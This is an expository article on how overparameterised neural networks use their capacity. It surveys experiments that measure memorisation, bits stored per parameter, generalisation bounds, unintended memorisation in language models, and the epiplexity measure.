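# How training uses the capacity of an overparameterised neural network: measuring memorisation, compressibility and internal structure

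## Capacity, memorisation and structure in a trained network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets those numbers using examples. For each example, the network produces an output, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct answer. An optimiser, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. The test error is the share of fresh examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and it estimates the true risk, the chance of a mistake on any new case. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between the training error and the true risk.

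Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training set in many different ways. A low training error therefore doesn't show whether the network stored the examples one by one, found rules that cover many of them, or did both. Before training, the weights can move in any direction. Once the network fits some data, its remaining degrees of freedom are the directions in which the weights can move without changing that fit. Does fitting data gradually use these up, and if so, does it do so by storing examples or by learning general rules? The answer bears on whether a trained network contains shared mechanisms (parts of its computation that many different inputs rely on) or something closer to a lookup table.

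### Networks that generalise can also fit noise

Classical learning theory ties generalisation to the capacity of a whole model class, which is how flexibly the set of functions an architecture can express fits arbitrary data. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that training error is a reliable guide to true risk for every function in the class if and only if that capacity is finite, and that the guarantee tightens as the capacity shrinks.

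The guarantee turned out to give almost no information about practical networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with a random class, and trained standard image networks on it with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, also without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of about 1.28 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and networks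 could still fit CIFAR-10 perfectly when the pictures themselves were replaced with noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each.

In a further experiment they randomised only part of the labels. Training error stayed at zero, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal and memorised the rest, so a network can learn rules and memorise examples in the same set of weights.

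Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied how memorising networks behave outside their training set. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but the random labels did not lead them to a common function. On unseen images, the networks grew more confident and disagreed more with one another, whereas networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set.

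The network still did not store each example in a separate slot. Attri and Guth counted how many times a network had to see each example before it fitted 95% of a training set of size n. With a fixed batch size, the count followed a + b/n. The constant a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, but b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. Larger random datasets thus needed fewer passes, which would be unexpected if the network learned each association independently. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, which consists of a fixed start-up requirement of about 75,000 plus a constant number per example. Such a start-up requirement need not mean that learning one example helps with another. But it cannot fully explain the decrease, which persisted for random labels when batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.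 Attri and Guth do not settle what the mechanism is.

Training a network on random labels shows its capacity to store data but does not directly measure what it stores on an ordinary task. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes a step towards measuring this by using extra outputs that predict random labels to probe memorisation layer by layer during normal training. In its experiments, memorisation could hinder generalisation and, in certain settings, help it.

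### Four weights and three examples

A linear model with four weights shows how weights lose freedom as a model fits its training examples. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. If training has to bring the squared error to exactly zero, each example imposes one linear equation on the weights.

- The input (1, 0, 0, 0) with label 2 forces w₁ = 2. Three free directions remain.
- The input (1, 1, 0, 0) with label 5 forces w₂ = 3. Two remain.
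- The input (0, 0, 1, 1) with label 4 forces w₃ + w₄ = 4. One remains: w₃ can rise while w₄ falls by the same amount.

Repeating the input (1, 0, 0, 0) removes no more free directions, because its equation already holds. The number of free directions is four minus the number of linearly independent inputs.

These labels came from a rule, the weights (2, 3, 1, 3). If we keep the inputs but replace the labels with three die rolls, say 5, 1 and 6, the equations become w₁ = 5, w₂ = −4 and w₃ + w₄ = 6, and the same single direction stays free. Zhang and colleagues state the general result that if the inputs are independent and there are at least as many weights as examples, an exact fit exists for any labels. If there are more weights than examples, there are infinitely many exact fits. The number of fixed directions therefore cannot distinguish memorising from learning a rule. Neither can curvature,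 the rate at which the loss rises when the weights move, because it is identical at all the exact solutions and, for squared error, its formula does not contain the labels.

The two models differ when a new input is a linear combination of inputs they have already fitted. The input (2, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The model trained on the rule correctly returns 7 for it, so fitting this example uses up no freedom. The model trained on the die returns 6, which a fresh roll will match one time in six. When the roll differs, no setting of the weights fits all four examples, even though one direction is still free. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues note the limiting case in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024): if the labels are a linear function of the inputs, a linear model can fit infinitely many samples.

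Training doesn't change the weights along the free direction, because each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input. Starting from zero, the rule-trained model therefore ends at (2, 3, 2, 2) rather than the rule's own weights, (2, 3, 1, 3). For the input (0, 0, 0, 1) it returns 2, where the rule gives 3. Of all the exact fits, (2, 3, 2, 2) has the smallest norm (the square root of the summed squares of the weights). Zhang and colleagues found that a small norm is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. In a linear fit to the MNIST handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

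### Where a nonlinear network differs

In a nonlinear network, many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this imbalance in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Such a network has 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all were equally likely. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. A few functions came up repeatedly, and all of these were simple by a standard compression measure. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can directly show only about ten of those orders,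 and the rest is extrapolation.

This unevenness gives random and rule-generated labels different costs. Let P be the share of parameter space whose functions match all m training labels, each of them yes or no. There are 2ᵐ possible labellings and their shares add up to one, so the average share is 2⁻ᵐ, and a random labelling will rarely have much more. The labels of a simple rule can have a vastly larger share. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect P to the expected test error ε through a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

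−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With P = 2⁻ᵐ and a large m, the bound permits an error of about one half, the same as guessing. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it limits the error to about 0.8%. Volume can therefore differ between two datasets that have the same count of directions.

The bound assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any weight setting that fits the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested a related claim, that most of these settings also generalise. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that the settings could in principle be counted. They then estimated how many settings reach each pair of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from accuracies it has already visited. Gradient descent reached higher test accuracy than a typical setting that fits,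 and this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. On tiny datasets, the optimiser therefore contributes a good deal to test accuracy that volume does not explain. The preference for simple functions also depends on the initial weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that some networks with a large initial weight scale favour complex functions instead.

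More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a model class, and that no theorem of that kind links the simplicity of one fitted model to generalisation. The bound above does not provide that link, because P describes all the settings that fit and the result depends on an assumption about how training samples them. A low complexity reading on a single trained network is evidence that it may generalise, but experiments have to establish how strong that evidence is.

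*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows most clearly how one network can hold both a rule and exceptions to it. It mathematically solves a model in which a fixed rule supplies most of the labels and coin flips supply the rest, which stand for facts. The learner is not told which labels are facts, and it must both recall them and apply the rule to new inputs. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, a linear model could not do both well at any strength of regularisation, because its single set of weights has to serve both purposes and weights that match the rule exactly get half the facts wrong. A much larger model, equivalent to an infinitely wide layer of random nonlinear units, recalled the facts almost perfectly and still generalised well. The part of its representation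 that is linear in the input carried the rule, and the higher-order parts were available to absorb the exceptions. Some nonlinearities did not achieve this, so extra parameters alone are not enough.

### Four quantities that share the name capacity

People who disagree about how much capacity a network has used are often referring to different quantities. The simplest is parameter count, which is four in the linear example and 1,649,402 in the small Inception network.

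Storage capacity is the largest number of bits about a dataset that a given architecture and training procedure can put into the weights. The procedure matters because the choice of loss can change how much a model fits. Farné and colleagues calculated that a large linear model can perfectly fit up to one random binary label per weight if it minimises squared error, and up to two with the hinge loss, which only requires outputs to lie far enough on the correct side of zero. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured a closely related quantity in real networks by enlarging the training set until the network could no longer fit all of it, checking each time that training had reached a genuine minimum. Networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled pictures than they had parameters. They fitted more with true labels, and convolutional networks could then fit more pictures than they had parameters. Dividing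 stored bits by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.785 for a family of small transformers, which is the storage they achieved and not an upper limit.

The effective number of parameters counts how many independent adjustments the fit makes use of. An early estimate is the generalised degrees of freedom, which Ye introduced in 1998 and Gao and Jojic, in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, extended to classifiers. Despite the name, it counts freedom that the data have used, the opposite of the free directions above. The quantity is the sum, over all training examples, of how strongly the network's output for an example responds to a change in that example's own label. To estimate it:

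1. Train the network and record its outputs on the training set.
2. Add Gaussian noise, scaled down by a factor of 100,000, to the labels.
3. Train again from the same random seed and record the outputs again.
4. Multiply each unscaled noise value by the change in the matching output, add up the products, and divide by the scaling factor of 10⁻⁵.

The four-weight model has 3 degrees of freedom after training on three independent examples, whether the labels come from the rule or the die. Gao and Jojic found 4 degrees of freedom in a nine-parameter network trained on exclusive-or, and roughly one per hundred parameters in networks trained on synthetic data. When they used the estimate to correct for overfitting, the resulting ranking of architectures was almost the same as the ranking from cross-validation, with rank correlations above 0.98. Using the raw parameter count instead roughly reversed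 the order.

The method is weak in the overparameterised case because any network whose outputs follow every label exactly gets a score equal to the number of distinct inputs, however it achieves the fit. For exclusive-or, that score is four. The method also needs outputs that vary smoothly with the labels. Gao and Jojic, who used smooth sigmoid networks, cite a 2015 paper by Janson, Fithian and Hastie on the problems that procedures with sudden jumps cause for the concept behind the method.

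Plasticity is a trained network's ability to learn new tasks from its current weights. It is not simply the network's total capacity minus the capacity already used. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. Training on random labels sometimes helped the networks learn the second task, and sometimes hurt because their later layers had specialised.

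### Bits, description length and two kinds of entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a random quantity is the average number of bits needed to state its value, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible values with probabilities p. A label chosen uniformly at random from ten classes has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels hold about 166,000 bits. Since the Inception network reproduced all of them from the pictures, its weights held at least that much information, or at least about a tenth of a bit per parameter.

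Description length measures both rules and exceptions in bits. A two-part description states a model and then corrects its errors. Suppose two people have the same 1,000 pictures and one wants to send the other a yes/no label for each. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If a rule takes 100 bits to state and is right on 950 pictures, its errors have an entropy of 0.286 bits per label, so the whole message takes 100 + 286 = 386 bits. If the labels are coin flips instead, the same rule is right about half the time, so the corrections take the full 1,000 bits and the message takes 1,100. A network that fits all 1,000 labels in the first case has stored the corrections in its weights. Those 286 bits are close to what researchers call unintended memorisation, which is information about particular training examples beyond what the general data distribution explains.

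A two-part description of the labels has to include the network's weights. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network takes nearly 53 million bits, over 300 times the entropy of the labels it stored, so the description is informative only if the weights have a much shorter code.

Entropy can also describe the weights themselves, in two senses that are easy to confuse. Parameter entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that behave almost like the trained ones. Pakman and colleagues provide a concrete example, although they group settings by accuracy, which is looser than grouping them by behaviour. Their smallest network has 75,958 two-valued weights, so its entropy is 75,958 bits before it is fitted to any data. If a fraction P of all settings fits the data, fitting lowers the entropy by log₂(1/P) bits. For 300 pictures with random labels from ten classes, the reduction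 is typically about 997 bits, or 1.3% of the total.

Weight-value entropy describes only the distribution of the numbers stored in one weight file. Shuffling those numbers leaves the entropy unchanged but ruins the network. In the four-weight example, (2, 3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 1, 3) lie on the same line of exact fits, so the volume of settings that fit the three examples is the same for both. The first has a weight-value entropy of 0.81 bits per weight, and the second, which is the true rule, has 1.5. A file that compresses well is therefore not proof that training has constrained the weights less, or that the network has found the rule.

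Besides counting directions, there are several ways to measure how a network uses its capacity. Training it on random data of known entropy measures how many bits it can store. Comparing that capacity with the size of a dataset helps to predict whether the network will memorise examples before it finds the rule. Sampling or perturbing the weights around a trained network estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) and the local volume, which describe how much of parameter space behaves alike. Quantisation, which rounds weights to a small set of values, tests how compactly they can be described. Training saved copies of a network on new tasks measures its plasticity. Removing selected components of the weights tests whether the network relies on them for many inputs or only for a few memorised examples.

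## Measuring how many bits a network has stored

The small Inception network stored at least a tenth of a bit per parameter, but its limit could be much higher, because CIFAR-10 has no more labels to test it with. Researchers find the limit by enlarging the dataset until the network can't store any more. They use random data so that the network can't learn a general rule and has to memorise every bit.

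### Filling a transformer with random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this with small language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Theirs were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and followed the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The procedure has six steps:

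1. Generate N sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, each sequence 704 bits and the whole dataset 704N bits.
2. Train a new network on the sequences. Morris and colleagues used a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each.
3. Compute the code length of every training sequence, which is −log₂ of the probability that the trained network gives it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can turn those probabilities into a code of almost exactly this length.
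4. Subtract each code length from 704 to get the bits saved, and add up the savings over all N sequences.
5. Repeat with larger datasets, and with several random seeds for each, until the total stops rising. The highest total is the estimate of the network's storage capacity.
6. Divide by the number of parameters.

If a network gives every correct token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode instead of 704, a saving of 640 bits. The method therefore counts partly learned sequences. The largest network in the published table of capacities has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, which is enough for about 35,700 complete sequences, or about 25 bits for each of a million sequences.

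For independently drawn sequences, adding up the savings one sequence at a time can miss information but cannot overstate it. For example, if the weights held only the bitwise difference between two random strings, they would contain no information about either string alone. Both strings would score zero, yet anyone who had one could recover the other. Morris and colleagues prove the general inequality that the sum over separate examples is at most the information about the whole dataset, which is at most the entropy of the trained weights.

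Networks of 16 shapes, with one to eight layers and 80,000 to 6.86 million parameters, stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 in the 32-bit format float32. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 in bfloat16 and from 3.02 to 4.23 in float32. The often-quoted figure of 3.6 is a rounded estimate for the bfloat16 networks, where a fit of capacity against parameter count gave 3.64. Morris and colleagues used that figure to predict how much a network would store when they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary instead of the number of sequences. The predictions were off by 1.7% and 1.8% on average.

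The table is the safer source for these numbers. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives the capacity of the 6.86-million-parameter network as 23.9 MB, which would be 28 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. The intended figure is probably 23.9 million bits, which is close to the table's 25.1 million.

Doubling the precision doubled the size of the weight file but raised the average capacity by only 9%. The two formats cover almost the same range of values, and float32 uses all 16 of its extra bits for finer digits of each number. Changing those digits barely alters the network's output, so training does little to determine their values. This explanation is an inference, but it agrees with a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in *Physics of Language Models* that networks kept essentially everything they had stored when their trained 16-bit weights were rounded to 8 bits.

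### Labels and facts

The oldest capacity result concerns the perceptron, a single layer of weights that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, retell an argument by the physicist David MacKay that treats the weights as a message. A sender and a receiver agree on a list of n inputs, and the sender wants to transmit a yes/no label for each. The sender trains a perceptron with d weights to produce those labels and sends only the weights. The receiver then runs the perceptron on the list to recover the labels. For random labels, this works with high probability when n is at most 2d and almost always fails when n is larger, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight.

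The limit comes from counting the labellings a perceptron can produce. For n inputs in general position (no accidental alignments), a perceptron with d weights can produce 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] different labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the perceptron has four weights, as in the linear example, but only the sign of its output has to be right, it can produce all 16 labellings of four inputs, exactly half of the 256 labellings of eight inputs, and only 464 of the 4,096 labellings of twelve. As the number of weights grows, the fall in this fraction around n = 2d becomes steeper. The threshold at n = 2d matches the two labels per weight that Farné and colleagues calculated for the hinge loss.

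Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for a similar constant in recurrent networks, which process an input over several time steps with the same weights. They trained the networks to match b random inputs to b random yes/no labels. If the network gets a fraction p of them right, it has stored

b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

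A network that gets 95% of 1,000 random binary labels right has stored 714 bits. Collins and colleagues used an automatic tuner to adjust the number of labels, the learning rate and other settings to make the stored total as large as possible, often over more than a thousand training runs per network size. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count, at 3 to 6 bits per parameter, and they settled on about 5. The activation function alone made a considerable difference. Networks restricted to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, reached only about 3.5 bits per parameter.

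Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts rather than arbitrary strings. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote the facts up as short English biographies. Most words in such a biography carry no facts, so the ordinary average loss over the text would be misleading. They instead summed the loss over the names and over the attribute values. For N people, the stored knowledge is

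N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) bits.

Here N₀ is the 160 million possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, including the person's pronoun. The model's average loss is p₁ for generating a name and p₂ for filling in that person's attributes, both in natural logarithms. A perfect model generates each of its N names with probability 1/N, so p₁ = ln N, and makes no mistakes on attributes, so p₂ = 0. With a million people, this gives 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits per set of attributes, or 55 million bits in total.

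Such a bound is meaningful only if the facts are random, because with one fixed list, someone could write the answers into the network's code and need no weights.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts when this required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so storing the facts about a million people takes roughly 30 million parameters. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples, the models could also use what they had stored to answer a direct question about a person's birthday.

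Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used no English text. Their networks took two tokens as input, a subject and a relation, and had to output the object randomly chosen for that pair. They fixed the number of facts and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn them all, instead of filling a network of fixed size. They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets.

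| Work | Network | Content stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKay's argument, in Sablayrolles and colleagues | Perceptron | Random yes/no labels | 2 |
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Random yes/no labels | About 5 (range 3 to 6) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Transformers | Facts in English biographies | 2 (at most 2.3) |
| Morris and colleagues | Transformers, bfloat16 | Random token sequences | 3.51 (2.86 to 3.94) |
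| Morris and colleagues | Transformers, float32 | Random token sequences | 3.83 (3.02 to 4.23) |
| Basareh and colleagues | One-layer transformers | Random three-part facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |

### What the constant depends on

Handling English uses some of a transformer's capacity, but this may not explain the gap between 2 and 3.5 bits. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography, capacity fell slightly, and they suggest that the models used some of it on the sentences themselves. But Basareh and colleagues used no sentences and still measured about 2 bits. They required perfect recall, whereas the random-token method counts partial learning, but Allen-Zhu and Li also counted partial learning. None of these experiments isolates the cause of the gap, so a constant measured on one kind of data may not apply to another.

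The number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on which parameters are counted. In the largest dataset of Basareh and colleagues, 49,920 facts carried about 700,000 bits. The network that learned them had 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers, which do the processing, and over 300,000 in its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token. Leaving out the embedding table, as studies of model size often do, would give about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Basareh and colleagues report that the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but every new entity also added a row to the embedding table. With all parameters included, storage levelled off near 2 bits per parameter.

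Peak capacity dropped to about 1 bit per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks for less time, showing each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. LLaMA and Mistral also stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2 after this shorter training. With 1,000 exposures, the three designs had stored about the same amount despite arranging their layers differently, and GPT-2 had matched the others even without its feed-forward layers.

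Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, and Basareh and colleagues object that this gives each example fewer exposures as the dataset grows. A million steps of 2,048 sequences is about 2 billion exposures in total. Each sequence is therefore seen about 57,000 times in a dataset of 35,700, roughly what the 6.86-million-parameter network could hold, but only about 500 times in a dataset of 4 million. The training curves in *How much do language models memorize?* show the effect, with runs on 4 and 8 million sequences ending about 18% and 45% below the plateau. The objection is therefore right about very large datasets, but it matters less for the capacity estimate, which is the highest total over all dataset sizes.

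Tuning can determine whether a network uses a rule. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which some facts followed from others, such as "B is a sibling of A" from "A is a sibling of B". When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, a network had to be as wide for these data as for unrelated facts, as if it had stored every fact separately. When they also tuned weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and the details of the learning-rate schedule, a narrower network was enough for the related facts. A capacity measurement on structured data can therefore reflect poor training as much as a lack of structure in the network.

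How much a model stores also depends on what else is in the training set. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies they wanted the model to learn with biographies of people who rarely reappeared, at a ratio of one useful token to seven useless ones. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models stored 20 times less of them than they did without the useless biographies. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The 0.785 bits per parameter in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* came from a random-label version of the same test, which also suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up.

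All the figures measured by training are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may miss settings that store more, and nobody can try every dataset or training schedule. The scoring rule can also miss information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the random-token test to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing language model. On one model, the adapter reduced the code length of new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so it had evidently learned what random tokens look like in general. But after 16,000 steps on the largest dataset, none of the training sequences had fallen below 704 bits, and the measured storage was zero. On another model, the adapter reached 2.00 bits per parameter on the largest dataset tested, so its real capacity may be higher.

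In theory, a transformer needs far fewer parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that about √N parameters are enough to memorise N labels, apart from logarithmic factors, if the input tokens are sufficiently distinct. A million random yes/no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to store about a thousand bits each. The construction does this with very precise parameters, and the small benefit of float32 suggests that ordinary training makes little use of such precision. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 bits, over four times the average that Morris and colleagues measured.

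### Separating memorisation from generalisation in real text

When a network compresses random tokens, all the bits it saves come from memorisation. On real text, it can also save bits because it has learned grammar, common phrases or arithmetic, and those savings apply equally to text it has never seen. Getting a model to reproduce a training passage therefore doesn't prove that it memorised the passage. For example, a model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ will output the value whether or not that calculation was in its training data.

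Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. For a passage x, let p(x) be the probability under the trained model and r(x) the probability under the reference model. The unintended memorisation of x is

log₂ max{p(x), r(x)} − log₂ r(x).

Encoding the passage x using only the general knowledge in the reference model takes −log₂ r(x) bits. Using whichever of the two models predicts x better takes −log₂ max{p(x), r(x)} bits. The formula gives the difference, which is the number of bits saved. If encoding the passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about it. If it takes 220 bits with the trained model, the reference model predicts the passage better, so the score is zero rather than −20.

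Morris and colleagues applied this to deduplicated 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. One reference model was the same size as the model under study but had trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was whichever model compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger. Against the oracle, total memorisation rose as the training set grew, reached a limit, and then declined. They interpret this to mean that the model fills its capacity with details of individual passages and, once there are too many passages, replaces those details with patterns that many passages share.

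The decline may come partly from the choice of reference. Suppose the oracle encodes a passage in 150 bits. A small model that trained on the passage needs 170 bits, and an identical model that never saw it would need 230. Training on the passage saved the small model 60 bits, but it scores zero because the oracle, which is better at language in general, still needs fewer bits. As the training set grows, each passage gets a smaller share of the capacity, and more passages score zero in this way. The total can then fall even if the weights still hold a good deal of information about particular passages.

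With the same-size reference, the score at the largest dataset has to be close to zero whatever the weights contain, because the model under study and its reference have the same size and the same training data. The reference has also trained on every passage being scored, and anything it memorised lowers the score. Taking the larger likelihood has the opposite effect and raises the score. Two models of similar quality will differ slightly on any passage, and the formula counts the difference only when the model under study gives the higher likelihood. Even passages that this model never saw can then receive a positive average score.

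These problems follow from the formula, and two checks can help with them. The first is to score held-out passages as well, which shows how much apparent memorisation comes from chance differences, so that this amount can be subtracted. The second is to use a reference model of the same size, trained on similar data without the passages in question, which comes closest to measuring the effect of training on them. This requires extra training runs, which are impractical for a large model.

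Some of the evidence in *How much do language models memorize?* does not rely on the reference model. Morris and colleagues tested whether models could complete a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on passages the models had never seen, so the remaining successes came from text that is easy to predict. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a form of double descent. These results support the view that models go from storing passages to finding patterns as the dataset outgrows their capacity, but they do not establish how many passage-specific bits remain.

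Membership inference is more sensitive than exact completion because it can detect clear traces of a passage that the model cannot reproduce. It classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. In some cases this classification reached an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 is a measure of accuracy, and random guessing scores 0.5 here) while the model completed none of the passages.

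Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts this score from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its dataset, then tested it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they chose three dataset sizes at which the curve predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the capacity to memorise keeps growing in proportion to parameter count in models much larger than the small networks. It doesn't confirm the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, because the curve would fit equally well with any other constant.

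### From small models to large ones

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB), an average of about 0.002 bits per training token. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, they could store 2 GB, or about 0.001 bits per token. Both estimates are extrapolations from smaller models. The models in the random-token experiments had at most about 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer, and those that learned biographies had at most 500 million.

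A model can store some texts verbatim even with such a small average per token, because models don't divide their capacity evenly. If a good reference model needs 3 bits per token for ordinary prose, storing a book of 100,000 tokens verbatim would take 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the total. The full 28.8 billion bits could hold 9.6 billion such tokens, or 0.06% of the training data. A model could therefore recite thousands of books with the same average per token. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* cites evidence that commercial language models (2026) can recall much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few tokens of its opening chapter.

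A passage can get a large share because it is repeated, as the experiments with 100 and 1,000 exposures suggest, or because it is rare. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could hold, with every duplicate removed. Seventeen of the twenty passages it memorised most contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. General knowledge of English doesn't help predict such a passage, so storing it saves many bits. For questions about privacy or copyright, the distribution of memorisation over passages is therefore much more informative than the average.

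### Epiplexity

Unintended memorisation measures what a model retains about particular examples. A different question is how much a model can learn from a dataset that isn't specific to individual examples. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of this based on two-part descriptions. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a computing limit T, and choose the one that minimises

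length of the program + expected code length of the data under the program.

The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program, in bits. The other term, time-bounded entropy, measures what remains unpredictable in the data for anyone with the same computing limit.

Epiplexity and the random-token test count information very differently. The network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits of random tokens, but the epiplexity of those tokens is close to zero. A program could save 25.1 million bits in encoding the data by listing some of the tokens, but the program itself would be about that much longer, so the total length would not fall. The best program is a very short one that gives all 2,048 possible tokens the same probability. Epiplexity is also a property of a dataset and a computing limit, whereas unintended memorisation is measured for one trained model and its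 training examples.

A limit on computation can change how much of a string counts as entropy. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short key into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from random. With unlimited computation, a short program could describe the string exactly, but within a realistic limit the string looks like noise and counts as entropy.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simpler method uses prequential coding, in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training recipe. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the current network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch, which keeps their networks identical, and repeat the process with the next. The total message length is the sum of the losses on the batches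 as they are sent. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the length of the data when encoded with the final network therefore gives an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network itself. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

For example, suppose a network trains on 3 million tokens, and its average loss is 4 bits per token over the first million, 3 over the second and 2.5 over the third, where it levels off. The estimate is 1 million × [(4 − 2.5) + (3 − 2.5) + 0] = 2 million bits. Each batch must be new to the network when its loss is measured. If the network trained repeatedly on the same random tokens, its loss would also fall, and the estimate would count memorised noise as structure. The estimate also depends on the training recipe, since a poorly chosen learning rate makes the loss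 fall more slowly and raises the estimate even though the data contains no more structure. Finzi and colleagues describe this method as a heuristic. Their more rigorous method trains a student network alongside a teacher and adds up the KL divergence between them, which measures how many extra bits are needed to encode the teacher's predictions using the student's.

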